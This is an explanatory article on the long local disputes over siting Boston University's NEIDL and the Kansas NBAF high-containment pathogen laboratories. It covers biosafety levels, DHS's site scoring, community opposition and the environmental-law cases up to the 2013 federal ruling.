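# Local siting disputes over high-containment pathogen laboratories whose accidents could spread worldwide

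## High-containment laboratories and the two disputes in outline

High-containment laboratories handle pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease and might spread if they escaped. In the United States, the term covers the two strictest of four biosafety levels, BSL-3 and BSL-4. Federal agencies, states, universities and private companies run these laboratories, and people who live nearby sometimes object to their location.

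Two American projects set off unusually long disputes. In Boston, residents of the South End and Roxbury fought the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL). Boston University built the NEIDL on Albany Street, largely with federal money, to study human diseases such as Ebola and plague. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose the university town of Manhattan, Kansas, for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF), an animal disease laboratory that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) now runs. Federal auditors and scientific reviewers doubted that DHS had shown the site to be safe.

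Both projects went through local approval procedures. A city health commission answers to its city, and an environmental study of a building starts with the building's surroundings. But if an accident in Boston started an influenza pandemic, most of the people who fell ill would live elsewhere and would not have been consulted about the Albany Street laboratory. Both disputes raise the question of whether a local approval procedure can deal properly with a hazard that may spread much further.

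The Boston dispute was about human disease, while the Kansas risk assessments dealt mainly with foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. Foot-and-mouth disease is not a human pandemic threat, but an outbreak could ruin farmers and close export markets far from Kansas. The Kansas laboratory also poses some risk to people, because DHS designed it to handle animal diseases that infect humans as well, some of them at BSL-4.

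### The four biosafety levels

The grades come from a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Its criteria, which Augusta University's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria* reproduces, rank the levels by how much protection they give to staff, the environment and the community. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, summarized the levels in *Biological Research Laboratories* (2007):

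- BSL-1 is for agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults.
- BSL-2 is for agents that spread through puncture wounds, mucous membranes or swallowing.
- BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and may cause serious or lethal infection.
- BSL-4 is for agents that pose a high individual risk of life-threatening disease, that may travel through the air, and against which no vaccine or therapy exists.

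Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. At BSL-1, people can work at an open bench, as in a school laboratory, and wash their hands afterwards. BSL-2 adds specific training, limits on who may enter during the work, and enclosed cabinets for any step that could splash or make a mist.

At BSL-3 and above, the building itself provides much of the containment. Staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. Ventilation keeps the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air leaks in rather than out. The USDA Office of Inspector General explained in *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) that a BSL-3 room must be airtight in certain circumstances and a BSL-4 room must always be airtight.

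The Boston laboratory shows the safeguards that BSL-4 adds. Patti Saris, the federal judge who heard the residents' lawsuit, described the design in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (2013). The BSL-4 suite is in the interior of the building and structurally separate from the rest. Its airlock doors interlock so that no two can open at once. Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, each rated to capture at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across. One filter lets through at most three such particles in ten thousand. Two in a row would let through roughly one in eleven million, if both are intact and work independently.

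That figure covers only air. An infected worker can also carry a pathogen out of the building, so laboratories have rules for staff too. BSL-4 staff in Boston wear fully enclosed suits with their own air supply. The air pressure inside such a suit is higher than in the room, so air flows out through a small tear. Workers leaving a suit laboratory go through a chemical shower, take the suit off in a separate room and then wash. Boston University also requires two researchers to be present for any BSL-3 or BSL-4 work.

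Large animals make containment harder. With mice, the cage or cabinet is the primary barrier and the room is the secondary one, but cattle are too large for containment cages. When cattle, pigs or horses stand loose in a room, its sealed, pressure-tested walls and exhaust filters become the primary barrier, as the facilities-planning publisher Tradeline explains, and the handler is inside it with the animal and the virus. The walls must also withstand more wear than laboratory walls normally do. USDA's design standards, which the USDA Office of Inspector General cites, require surfaces that withstand urine, feces, disinfectant, and hosing with detergent in water at 180 degrees Fahrenheit (82 degrees Celsius). Gates and pens have to steer several species safely through corridors and loading bays.

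The United States has a separate label, BSL-3Ag ("agriculture"), for animal facilities that handle BSL-3 agents that could cause great economic harm if they reached the country's livestock. In this one category, the precautions reflect damage to an industry as well as danger to people. Foot-and-mouth virus falls under it, according to the *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) by the National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies whose committees reviewed the risk assessments of both laboratories. Large-animal work at BSL-4 is rarer. In 2012 the council counted only three other facilities in the world that could do it, in Australia, Canada and Germany, and the German one was still being tested.

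### Deadly is not the same as contagious

Agents go into BSL-4 because they cause deadly disease for which there is no treatment, whether or not they pass easily from person to person. The four levels therefore do not rank agents by how much damage an escape would do. In 2007, a National Research Council committee told the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of the Boston laboratory, that some agents in BSL-3 laboratories may present more serious risks than BSL-4 agents do. Saris quoted the committee on this point in her ruling.

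Ebola virus is the standard example of a BSL-4 pathogen. It causes a hemorrhagic fever that kills a large share of those who catch it, and it spreads through direct contact with infected people or animals and their blood. Scientists have hypothesized that it could also spread through the air, but the evidence before the court indicated that it spreads by contact. The 1918 influenza virus and the coronavirus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) are classified one level lower, at BSL-3, and both spread through the air.

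A pathogen that spreads widely can kill more people than a deadlier one that does not. Suppose one pathogen kills half of those it infects but dies out after twenty cases, while another kills one in fifty but infects a million people. The first kills ten people and the second kills twenty thousand. The difference depends mostly on whether each case infects, on average, more than one other person. If it infects fewer, the outbreak shrinks by itself, but if it infects more, the outbreak grows until immunity, public health measures or changes in behavior stop it, and by then it may be far from where it began. Secondary transmission, in which an infected person passes the infection to others, could therefore spread the harm from a laboratory accident to distant communities.

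Public argument in Boston nonetheless focused on BSL-4, the highest containment level. In 2014 Charles Yancey, a city councilor, was still recommending a citywide ban on BSL-4 research. The ban would have kept Ebola out of the Albany Street laboratory, but by itself it would not have covered work on 1918 influenza or SARS, which are the more plausible ways for an accident in Boston to reach people elsewhere. BSL-4 agents can still endanger the neighbors, and they are not necessarily less contagious. The definition of BSL-4 allows for airborne agents, and laboratories often keep a poorly understood relative of a dangerous virus at that level until they know more about it.

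### Why the United States built more of them

In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax went through the US mail. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, 22 people in four states and Washington, D.C., developed the disease and five died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on such pathogens, concluded that the country's most notable civilian weakness was a shortage of high-containment space for developing vaccines, tests and drugs.

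The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases called for more laboratories in its February 2002 strategic plan, then offered to pay up to 75 percent of the cost of building them. The Government Accountability Office counted two awards for National Biocontainment Laboratories, which would include BSL-4 space, and thirteen for regional laboratories, which would go no higher than BSL-3. The two national awards went to Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston.

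The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2009, in *Biodefense labs make bad neighbors, residents say*, that federal funding for civilian biodefense had risen from $690 million in 2001 to $5.4 billion in 2008, and that the number of known BSL-4 laboratories had grown from five to fifteen. That increase partly reflected laboratories that were not operating, because the fifteen included the Boston laboratory, which was finished but shut, and the Kansas laboratory, which did not yet exist. NIH had reported only four BSL-4 laboratories in operation in May 2006. The government had no firm number for the larger class of laboratories that study less dangerous agents, and a congressional research estimate ranged from 386 to 630.

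Separate agencies had paid for the expansion in separate budget cycles, each according to what it thought it lacked, and by 2009 GAO could still find no assessment of how many laboratories the country needed. GAO thought this understandable in an emergency. But residents of host communities who asked why a laboratory was needed could get only the sponsor's reasons, with no national plan to check them against.

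Supporters and critics of the new laboratories also both cited the anthrax case. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Supporters argued that the attack showed the country needed better countermeasures. Critics argued that gates and guards do not stop an insider and that more laboratories meant more insiders. A bipartisan study for Congress in December 2008 partly supported both sides, warning that the threat of bioterrorism was rising and that the rapid growth of the laboratories had created risks of its own.

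### The Boston laboratory

NIH said the Boston laboratory would study emerging infectious diseases and develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for them. It would also develop animal models, train scientists and support the national response in a biodefense emergency. Mark Klempner, who headed the laboratory in 2009, told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would do no secret government work and that nobody there would be allowed to make a pathogen more dangerous. David Ozonoff, a professor at the university's school of public health, said he trusted his colleagues but regarded the laboratory as part of the biodefense enterprise, where nobody could know how others would use the results.

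Saris recounted most of the sequence up to her ruling:

- October 2002: NIAID invited proposals for a national biocontainment laboratory.
- September 2003: NIAID awarded Boston University Medical Center $128 million for construction.
- December 2005: NIH issued its environmental impact statement, the detailed study that federal law requires for projects with significant effects. In February 2006 it approved the funding.
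- May 2006: Residents sued NIH in federal court. In August a state court, in a separate case, found the environmental report under Massachusetts law inadequate.
- November 2007: A National Research Council committee told NIH that its new draft risk assessment was "not sound and credible."
- 2009: The building stood complete, at a cost of $198 million, and could not open.
- July 2012: NIH published its final supplementary risk assessment, which compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one and found the risk to the public very low at all three.
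- September 2013: Saris ruled for NIH.
- 2012 to 2014: Research began at BSL-2 and then at BSL-3.
- December 2017: The Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health authority, gave final approval for BSL-4 research, with a review of every project.
- 2020: The laboratory paused its other research to work on the virus that causes COVID-19.

From the request for proposals to the last approval took fifteen years, and for more than half of that time the building already stood.

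### The Kansas laboratory

The Kansas laboratory grew out of a 2004 presidential directive for DHS and USDA to plan safe, modern laboratories for foreign animal diseases and for zoonotic diseases, which pass between animals and people. It was to replace the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, an aging facility on an island off New York. The move reversed a long-standing precaution. The National Research Council noted that the United States has been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929 and that federal policy has kept the live virus off the mainland since 1937. Cattle from the region around Manhattan, Kansas, also travel to the rest of the country.

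The second task, working with large livestock infected with BSL-4 agents, was new to the United States, where no laboratory could house cattle at that level. A virus that passes from farm animals to people may have to be studied in the farm animals themselves.

In Boston a lawsuit did most of the delaying. In Kansas the check came from Congress, which controlled the construction money:

- January 2006: DHS began to look for a site.
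- January 2009: DHS selected Manhattan after an environmental impact statement that covered six sites.
- Fiscal year 2010: Congress froze construction funds until DHS had written a site-specific risk assessment and the National Research Council had reviewed it.
- 2010: The council found that the assessment underestimated both the risk and the cost of an accidental release of foot-and-mouth virus.
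- 2011: Congress demanded a revised assessment and a second review.
- 2012: DHS delivered the revision in February, and the council published its evaluation later that year.
- 2013: Work started on the site's utility plant. The groundbreaking for the laboratory itself followed in 2015.
- June 2019: DHS and USDA agreed on a transfer of the laboratory to USDA.
- May 2023: The two departments held a ribbon-cutting, and BSL-1 work began in June.
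- February 2024: USDA took over the $1.25 billion facility and started BSL-2 work.
- July 2026: The USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the laboratory was still working only at BSL-1 and BSL-2, with no date set for BSL-4.

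## How the sites were chosen and whose agreement was sought

Boston University offered its own medical campus for the Boston laboratory. For the Kansas laboratory, DHS advertised for a site and states competed to host it. Officials in both places claimed local support, which can mean that elected leaders invited the laboratory, that residents spoke at a hearing where the agency had to listen but still made the decision, or that someone outside the agency with the power to block the project agreed to it. People call all of these consent, but in these two disputes the people who invited the laboratory, those who spoke at hearings and those who could block it were rarely the same.

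### Boston University's bid

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases invited proposals in October 2002, and Boston University proposed to build on Albany Street, in what the Los Angeles Times described as one of the city's poorest neighborhoods. Klare Allen, a once-homeless mother who became a leading opponent, learned of the plan at a public meeting in 2002. She remembered hearing about anthrax, Ebola and bubonic plague, and she and her friends decided to keep the laboratory out. Residents heard of the project before the university won any money for it, but the university already had a location in mind, so they could only argue about that site.

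In September 2003 the institute chose Boston over competing sites. Miller reported in *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab* that the institute promised $128 million toward a projected cost of $178 million, or about 72 percent, close to its limit of 75 percent. The university had to find the other $50 million. It also needed redevelopment and zoning approval from the city. Mayor Thomas Menino and most city councilors supported the project. Miller's source for this was Allen, who had no reason to exaggerate the city's support. NIH forecast 660 permanent jobs paying a combined $33 million a year, an average of $50,000 per job.

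Opponents said that nobody should study Ebola and other incurable diseases in a crowded city. In April 2004, 146 professors at Massachusetts universities similarly wrote to the mayor and the university's trustees that the risk of human error or a terrorist attack was too great to accept. Their letter made it harder to treat the dispute as one between scientists and frightened neighbors. The trustees could still have withdrawn the project, and the mayor could have opposed it in the city's own approval process, but neither did.

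### The tularemia infections

In 2004, three Boston University workers caught tularemia, a bacterial disease that people usually get from ticks or infected animals. They caught a lethal strain in an existing laboratory that was less secure than the planned one. All three recovered. The university and the city revealed the infections only in January 2005, and Miller reported that the controversy then intensified.

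Tularemia does not pass from person to person, so the sick workers were no danger to the neighbors. The late disclosure was the larger problem, because people who live beside a laboratory depend on its operator to tell them when something goes wrong. The operator was asking the neighborhood to trust it with deadlier agents, but residents did not hear about the infections until the following year.

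Supporters, including Thomas Moore, the medical campus's acting provost, replied that the accident was irrelevant because researchers in the new BSL-4 laboratories would wear sealed suits. That is a reasonable point about BSL-4, but the building would also contain BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories, and 1918 influenza belongs at BSL-3. Better suits also would not make the university report an accident sooner.

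When NIH gave its final approval in February 2006, Allen conceded that the university would get its building but said opponents would now make sure it followed every rule. Residents sued three months later.

### How DHS ran its competition

The search for the other site opened with the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Request for Expression of Interest for Potential Sites* (2006). DHS wanted at least 30 acres for a building of about 500,000 square feet, and it invited governments, universities, companies and alliances of these to propose a place. It would judge the proposals on four criteria:

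- Research capabilities: nearby medical, veterinary and agricultural programs that fitted the laboratory's mission.
- Workforce: scientists and technicians to recruit, and police, fire and hospital services that could help in an emergency.
- Acquisition, construction and operations: land, roads, airports, utilities and environmental suitability.
- Community acceptance: letters of support from local and state governments, farm producers' groups, industry and universities.

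DHS judged community acceptance by letters from organizations. It did not ask bidders for a ballot or a survey of nearby residents. It wanted to hear from national farm groups as well as local ones, so in that respect the criterion extended beyond the host community.

DHS received 29 proposals for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility Site Selection Process* (2010). It cut the list to 18 sites in August 2006. In December it wrote to the remaining bidders that it would strongly prefer free land, new roads and utilities, and a site that farm groups and community members supported or at least did not oppose. One site dropped out, and teams of federal employees visited the other 17 in April and May 2007, following the same schedule at each.

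Jay Cohen, the under secretary who made the selection, described the scoring in the Department of Homeland Security's *Final Selection Memorandum* (2007). Reviewers from several federal agencies marked each site out of 100. A mark of 90 or more counted as excellent, 80 to 89 very good, 70 to 79 satisfactory and 50 to 69 marginal. The reviewers first worked alone, then met in committees to agree on marks, and a steering committee made recommendations to Cohen.

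That committee recommended four sites: Manhattan, Kansas; Athens, Georgia; San Antonio, Texas; and Butner, North Carolina. Cohen added Flora, Mississippi, although the committee had ranked 13 sites above it. He believed Battelle, a research contractor in the Mississippi bid, could make up for the lack of suitable research nearby. He then added Plum Island because federal environmental law requires an agency to study all reasonable alternatives. In November 2008 the steering committee unanimously recommended Manhattan. Cohen agreed, and DHS published the decision in January 2009.

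Seventeen members of Congress from Texas and Georgia, two of the losing states, asked the inspector general to look for bias. They had some grounds for suspicion. Cohen had met elected officials representing four of the five mainland finalists, although committee members and a department lawyer worried about how this would look. He had also reappointed to an advisory committee a scientist who sat on the board of the Kansas Bioscience Authority, one of the two bodies behind the Kansas bid. Cohen said he had not known of the connection.

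The inspector general found that the meetings had made the contest look unfair, but he found no evidence that they had changed the result. The scoring records support his conclusion. His staff could trace every change of rating to a written reason, and Flora, the site that seemed to have benefited most from Cohen's favor, lost. He relied largely on interviews with the people involved to judge their motives. The complaint he was answering concerned fairness between bidders, and a contest that treats bidders equally can still give little say to a rancher two counties away from the winning site. He also did not examine the technical quality of the environmental study.

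### What community acceptance was worth

According to the inspector general, the Department of Homeland Security gave research the most weight and the other three criteria equal weight. The department's *Memorandum for the Record* (2008) gives Plum Island 86 for research, 83 for workforce, 82 for acquisition, construction and operations, and 74 for community acceptance, with a weighted average of 83. The weights can be estimated from these marks.

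Let *w* be the weight on research. The average of the other three marks is 79.7, so:

86*w* + 79.7(1 − *w*) = 83

This gives a *w* of about 0.53 and leaves about 0.16 for each of the other criteria. These weights are approximate because DHS rounded its figures, but research made up about half of the total and community acceptance about a sixth. If a site's mark for community acceptance fell by ten points, its total would fall by less than two points.

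For the final choice, however, the steering committee stopped using numbers and gave each site color-coded ratings. It had also decided that the sites hardly differed in environmental effects or in the risk of a release, a judgment that reviewers of the Kansas project would later dispute. With risk out of the comparison, the original four criteria had to separate the finalists. The Department of Homeland Security's *Record of Decision for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2009) contains the department's verdict on each:

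| Site | Support, as DHS judged it | Land and money | Research nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, Kansas | Very strong | Large offer without conditions | Veterinary and agriculture colleges, and a BSL-3 institute for livestock diseases |
| Flora, Mississippi | Exceptionally strong | Large offer | Weak, with no veterinary school |
| San Antonio, Texas | Very strong | Good offer, but mostly conditional | A BSL-4 laboratory, but no veterinary school |
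| Athens, Georgia | Strong among politicians, with organized opposition among residents | Small share of the cost | Strong, but focused on poultry |
| Butner, North Carolina | Strong local opposition and limited political support | Minimal offer | Three major universities and many BSL-3 laboratories |
| Plum Island, New York | Political opposition to BSL-4 at every level of government | Federal land, but much higher building costs | Mainly foot-and-mouth disease |

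Flora had the strongest local support but lost because its research base and workforce were weak. San Antonio had nearly as much support and also lost. Local support alone was not enough to win, but the lack of it counted against Butner, Athens and Plum Island.

In the first round, reviewers scored offers to share costs as part of the community acceptance criterion. DHS only later asked about them under acquisition, construction and operations. A former deputy secretary had told the department to seek such contributions so that it could ask Congress for less. A government's offer to pay is stronger evidence of its support than a letter, which costs nothing. But a state legislature can pay for a laboratory in a town where most of the legislators do not live, and counting money as acceptance can underrate a willing town whose state will not pay.

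The Kansas Legislature approved up to $105 million in revenue bonds in 2008, according to SSTI (2008), an organization that follows technology-based economic development. The Kansas side also offered the land and the use of Kansas State University's Biosecurity Research Institute. KSAL, a Kansas radio station, reported a further $35 million for research. Texas tried to add $56.3 million to its offer in September 2008, after the deadline for final offers. DHS refused to consider the addition and wrote that Manhattan, Kansas, would have been the better value even with the added money.

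### Supporters and critics in Kansas

Kansas politicians wanted the laboratory badly. Meat+Poultry, a trade publication, reported that Senators Sam Brownback and Pat Roberts celebrated the decision and that Brownback promised to work for full funding. The president of Manhattan's chamber of commerce said that it "really puts us on the map," a remark that the North Carolina newspaper Indy Week repeated with some sarcasm. dvm360's *DHS firm on Kansas site for bio-defense research lab* reported the argument of Tom Thornton, president of the Kansas Bioscience Authority, that studying foot-and-mouth disease in Kansas was no more dangerous than studying human diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. It also reported a promised 1,500 jobs and $3.5 billion for the local economy.

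DHS's own estimates were lower. It expected the laboratory to create 250 to 350 direct jobs once it was running, with a combined income of $27 million to $30 million a year. It also expected 1,300 to 1,614 temporary construction jobs at any of the sites, so the promised 1,500 jobs were probably mostly in construction. The Kansas supporters' forecast of $3.5 billion over 20 years comes to $175 million a year, roughly six times the direct income. It presumably includes construction and the spending that passes through other businesses. Residents who relied on the supporters' forecast would have expected much more than a few hundred laboratory jobs.

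DHS credited Manhattan with very strong support from officials and "stakeholders," a term that can include livestock producers, whose letters DHS had asked for in 2006. But people who commented on the Kansas site worried about the number of cattle in the region and what a release would do to their owners. About 60 people and organizations responded to the final environmental impact statement in December 2008, and most of the comments opposed the choice of Manhattan. Some warned of tornadoes and of losses to ranchers and farmers, and many of the critics wanted DHS to upgrade Plum Island instead. The site therefore drew serious objections despite support from the state's leaders, though the commenters were not a random sample of the public, so we can't infer from their comments what most Kansans thought.

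### Butner

Butner is a small town north of Raleigh and Durham. According to Indy Week, residents still found unexploded ordnance in their yards, left from a World War II training camp, and an abandoned toxic waste site lay three blocks from the main street. Activists in Granville County had spent 20 years defeating other unwanted projects, including a particle collider.

The bid began with an invitation from officials. Some 30 organizations backed it, as WRAL's *Residents Voice Concerns Over Bio-Defense Lab* reported, and elected officials praised it at a public meeting in September 2007. Backers' estimates of its economic benefits differed. Officials in WRAL's *Granville Commissioners Pull Support of Bioterror Lab* cited up to 450 jobs and $1.65 billion for the local economy, while supporters in WRAL's *Raleigh opposes Butner bio-lab* cited up to 500 jobs and $6 billion over two decades.

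The Granville Non-Violent Action Team, one of the groups behind those earlier victories, campaigned against the laboratory for more than a year. Indy Week reported that a member, Elaine McNeil, spoke to a crowd of 500 at the start. The local television station ABC11 reported that the town council at first voted down a motion to withdraw its support and chose to wait for more information.

In May 2008 GAO questioned whether anyone could safely study foot-and-mouth disease on the mainland. Doug Berger, the state senator for Granville County, had praised the proposed laboratory in 2007, but he told county commissioners in neighboring Durham that GAO's findings had changed his mind. Indy Week reported that the Butner Town Council, Granville County's commissioners, Raleigh's city council and the area's congressman, Brad Miller, also came out against the site or withdrew their support.

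Durham County's commissioners then voted 4 to 1 to oppose the laboratory, after hearing from the people who would have to respond to an accident. The county's public health director, Brian Letourneau, asked who would contain infected mosquitoes if they escaped. Its emergency manager said the county lacked the resources. A local fire department wrote that its members had neither the training nor the equipment, and added, "Do not ask us to assume this risk." Several residents complained that DHS had barely considered the 7,000 people in nearby hospitals, prisons and other institutions, who could not easily leave.

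Butner was the top-ranked finalist in 2007, with a score of 94 against Flora's 81, but DHS rejected it eighteen months later. DHS recorded that opposition had grown until some federal and state politicians withdrew their backing, and it listed both the opposition and the lack of political support among its reasons.

Opposition was probably not the only reason Butner lost. North Carolina had offered very little money, while Kansas and other states had offered more than $100 million. Warwick Arden, a dean at North Carolina State University and one of the bid's main supporters, expected Butner to lose for both reasons. The two may have been connected, since legislators have little reason to fund a project that their constituents are fighting. Under the 2007 weights, a loss of 30 points for community acceptance would have lowered Butner's total by about five points, to 89, still well ahead of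 Flora. Butner's residents had more influence than the scoring formula gave them because they changed their politicians' minds and DHS had dropped the formula by the end.

In 2009, Bradley Buswell, then DHS under secretary for science and technology, answered GAO's criticisms by citing strong public support at all five mainland sites, dvm360 reported. One of those sites was in North Carolina, where DHS had recorded strong opposition a few months earlier.

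### Who could have said no

Everyone near a finalist site had the chance to speak at meetings DHS held around all six sites and in Washington, D.C. More than 1,350 people attended in 2007. More than 1,770 attended the 2008 meetings on the draft environmental impact statement, and 378 of them spoke. The meetings had some effect, because DHS cited the hostile comments at Butner and Athens when it rejected those sites. Comments on the final choice had no visible effect. DHS concluded that they contained nothing substantially new and published its decision four days after the comment period ended.

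The Durham commissioners' vote was not binding. They could only ask the North Carolina consortium to withdraw, and Arden would not promise that it would. A bidder could withdraw its own site, and the Mississippi group withdrew one of its three remaining sites in April 2007 because of other plans for the land. The Kansas legislature could have badly weakened that state's bid by declining to issue the bonds. Residents of Manhattan could attend the meetings and lobby those legislators, but the DHS procedure gave them no vote.

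By law, nobody could study live foot-and-mouth virus on the mainland unless the Secretary of Agriculture found the work necessary and in the public interest, so the Secretary could refuse on behalf of the whole country. In the Farm Bill of May 2008, Congress directed the Secretary to issue a permit for one successor to Plum Island, while DHS was still comparing sites. Livestock owners across the country thus lost the protection of the Secretary's separate judgment before they knew where the virus would go, although Congress still controlled the construction money.

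Boston's city government had stronger powers. It could have withheld redevelopment or zoning approval at the start, and the research still needed the Boston Public Health Commission's permission. The City Council could also ban a whole class of work, and it considered doing so in 2014.

Supporters and opponents of Charles Yancey's proposed ban on BSL-4 research filled the council chamber for a long hearing on April 16. About four weeks later, the council rejected the ban by eight votes to five. Boston University, an interested party, reported the vote in *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation*. In that account, Michelle Consalvo, who handled the university's government relations, credited the result to the building's safety measures and security.

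The councilors who voted no may well have found those measures convincing. They were also voting on a building that had been finished since September 2008. The city would have lost a federal grant and promised jobs if it had refused in 2003, but by 2014 a refusal would have left the university with a completed BSL-4 suite that it could not use for BSL-4 work.

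## What environmental law let residents demand

Boston residents had no vote on the laboratory, but they could challenge its environmental studies in court. Two laws required these studies. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which binds federal agencies, applied because NIH was paying for most of the building. The Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act, which binds state agencies, applied because the developer needed permits and was receiving state money.

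NEPA requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the action's effects, any unavoidable harm and the alternatives. The agency may then choose the most harmful option if it thinks the benefits justify the harm. A reviewing judge asks whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, and can overturn a choice that was arbitrary or broke a legal requirement. Saris cited the Supreme Court's summary that NEPA prevents uninformed decisions but not unwise ones.

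The Massachusetts procedure, which Justice Spina set out for the state's highest court in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), has more steps. A developer notifies the Secretary of Environmental Affairs, who decides whether the project needs an environmental impact report and what the report must cover. The developer writes a draft, anyone may comment on it, and the Secretary rules on whether it is adequate. The process then repeats for a final report. By issuing a certificate, the Secretary confirms that the agencies that issue permits have the information they need, but does not approve the project. Those agencies must find that the developer has taken all feasible measures to limit damage, a finding NEPA does not require.

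The state law also defines environmental damage as damage to the natural resources of Massachusetts, so an epidemic in Ohio would not obviously count. Residents can get into court fairly easily, though, because a group of ten citizens can sue over a breach of the act. McGregor Law's *State's High Court Gives Green Light to Ten-Citizen Suit Seeking MEPA Review* explains this rule in an account of a later case. Ten Boston residents brought such a suit.

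### The state case

The developer was University Associates, a partnership tied to Boston University and Boston Medical Center. In August 1999 it told the state that it planned two research buildings, a parking facility and a helipad. It did not mention a high-containment laboratory; NIH did not invite proposals for one until 2002.

University Associates filed its draft report on September 30, 2003, the day the university won the federal money. An assistant secretary had said the 1999 list of topics could stand if the draft also analyzed the changed project. The draft covered wind, shadows, solar glare, parking and sewers, but not the research or what an accident could do to the neighbors. Alternatives for Community & Environment, a Roxbury organization, objected in a long letter and asked for a comparison with less populated places. The Secretary passed the draft but told University Associates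 to respond to that letter and to study a worst case in which containment failed.

University Associates chose anthrax for its worst case. Its consultants assumed that someone dropped a container of ten billion dry spores while every containment system failed. They calculated that 400,000 spores would float in breathable form and that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, or in practice none. The arithmetic may well be right, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the scenario left out accidents in which an escaped pathogen keeps spreading outside the building. The final report's discussion of other sites consisted only of brief remarks about the national need for such laboratories and Boston's strength in biomedical research.

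The Secretary certified the report on November 15, 2004. Three days earlier, the state laboratory had confirmed the tularemia infection among the university's workers, but University Associates did not notify the Secretary until February 2005. She could have reopened the review if University Associates had concealed a material fact, but she decided that it had not.

On August 2, 2006, Judge Ralph Gants of Suffolk Superior Court ruled for the residents. According to *Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab* (2006), he called the state's approval "arbitrary and capricious." Nobody had studied the escape of a contagious pathogen, or asked whether the consequences would be much milder in a less crowded place. Gants also suspended state and city decisions about land for the project that were based on the report.

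Katsnelson reported in *Another bump for Boston biolab* that the Supreme Judicial Court unanimously upheld his ruling on December 13, 2007. The developers had argued that the state act covers only likely damage and that an escape was very unlikely. Spina instead asked whether an escape would be likely to do damage if it happened, and an escape of a contagious pathogen in a dense neighborhood plainly would. The difference is important for any hazard that is improbable but very large, because on the developers' reading, a laboratory with good enough locks and filters would never have to describe a disaster.

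The act requires developers to study "reasonable alternatives," and Spina left open whether that normally includes other locations. He ruled against University Associates because the Secretary had told it to respond to the Roxbury letter, which asked about other locations, and it had not. Without that letter, the residents might have lost on this point.

Justice Robert Cordy agreed with the outcome but wanted to limit the ruling's reach. He wrote that hospitals, nursing homes, prisons and food plants might also release contagious germs, and that the ruling should not force all of them to prepare worst-case studies. Eliason and Richmond (2008), in *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary*, called the decision unusual because the Secretary normally has so much discretion. The ruling probably helped later opponents of other projects less than the result suggests, because a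 Secretary who had never asked for a worst case might well have won.

### The federal case waits for a new study

Klare Allen, several neighbors and the Conservation Law Foundation, a New England environmental group, filed their federal suit on May 18, 2006, asking Saris to stop NIH from funding the laboratory. Mark Klempner, the laboratory's director, responded that the approval process had been "rigorous and thorough," according to Miller in *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes*. But NIH's impact statement had compared only two options, helping to build the laboratory in Boston or not helping.

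Six weeks after Gants ruled in the state case, NIH and the university told Saris that they would study releases of contagious pathogens and less populated sites after all. The university's spokeswoman called the offer voluntary. Laura Maslow-Armand, a lawyer for the residents, told Miller she thought the university wanted to avoid an injunction and repair an impression of bad faith (*Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*).

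On October 20, 2006, Saris postponed her decision on the injunction. She let construction continue because the building could still house less dangerous research if the new study's findings were unfavorable to BSL-4 work. She also refused to bar BSL-2 and BSL-3 research there, according to *Court ruling says Biosafety lab construction may continue* (Jahnke, 2006), an article for the university's news service.

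Her reasoning protected the money already spent, but it also let the university build in Boston while NIH was supposed to be comparing Boston with other places. Every month of construction made a move more expensive. The university expected the study to take four to six months, but NIH published the final version in July 2012, almost six years later.

State officials helped set the standard for that study by supplying the questions for the National Research Council committee that found NIH's first draft unsound in 2007. In April 2009, with no final study expected soon, Judge Saris put the federal case on hold.

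### The judgment of September 2013

After NIH reaffirmed its choice of Boston in January 2013, both sides asked Saris to decide the case. She considered each of the residents' objections and rejected them all, though she found some much stronger than others.

The residents first challenged the need for the laboratory. The Conservation Law Foundation's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) argued that NIH still relied on a panel's 2002 finding that high-containment space was short, although many laboratories had opened since. In 2010 the residents had also sent NIH a paper that argued newer techniques reduced the need to work with live pathogens. NIH replied that it still agreed with the panel. Saris accepted NIH's position because Congress had called for a major expansion of biodefense research in 2002, and because expert bodies, including the National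 Research Council, had continued to support building such laboratories. Their support did not show how many laboratories would be enough, and NEPA gave Saris no good way to examine that question. She could review whether NIH's purpose was reasonable, but she could not make NIH draw up a national plan.

NIH had added two alternative sites, in suburban Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and rural Peterborough, New Hampshire, but assumed the same building there as in Boston. The residents pointed out that the Boston site had 14 acres, Tyngsborough 210 and Peterborough 700, so a laboratory outside the city could be lower and more spread out, with different security. NIH answered that any building would have to meet the same standards, that a different shape would not prevent a needlestick, and that its earthquake scenario already assumed the building collapsed and released everything. Saris found that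 the residents had not explained what a different design would change.

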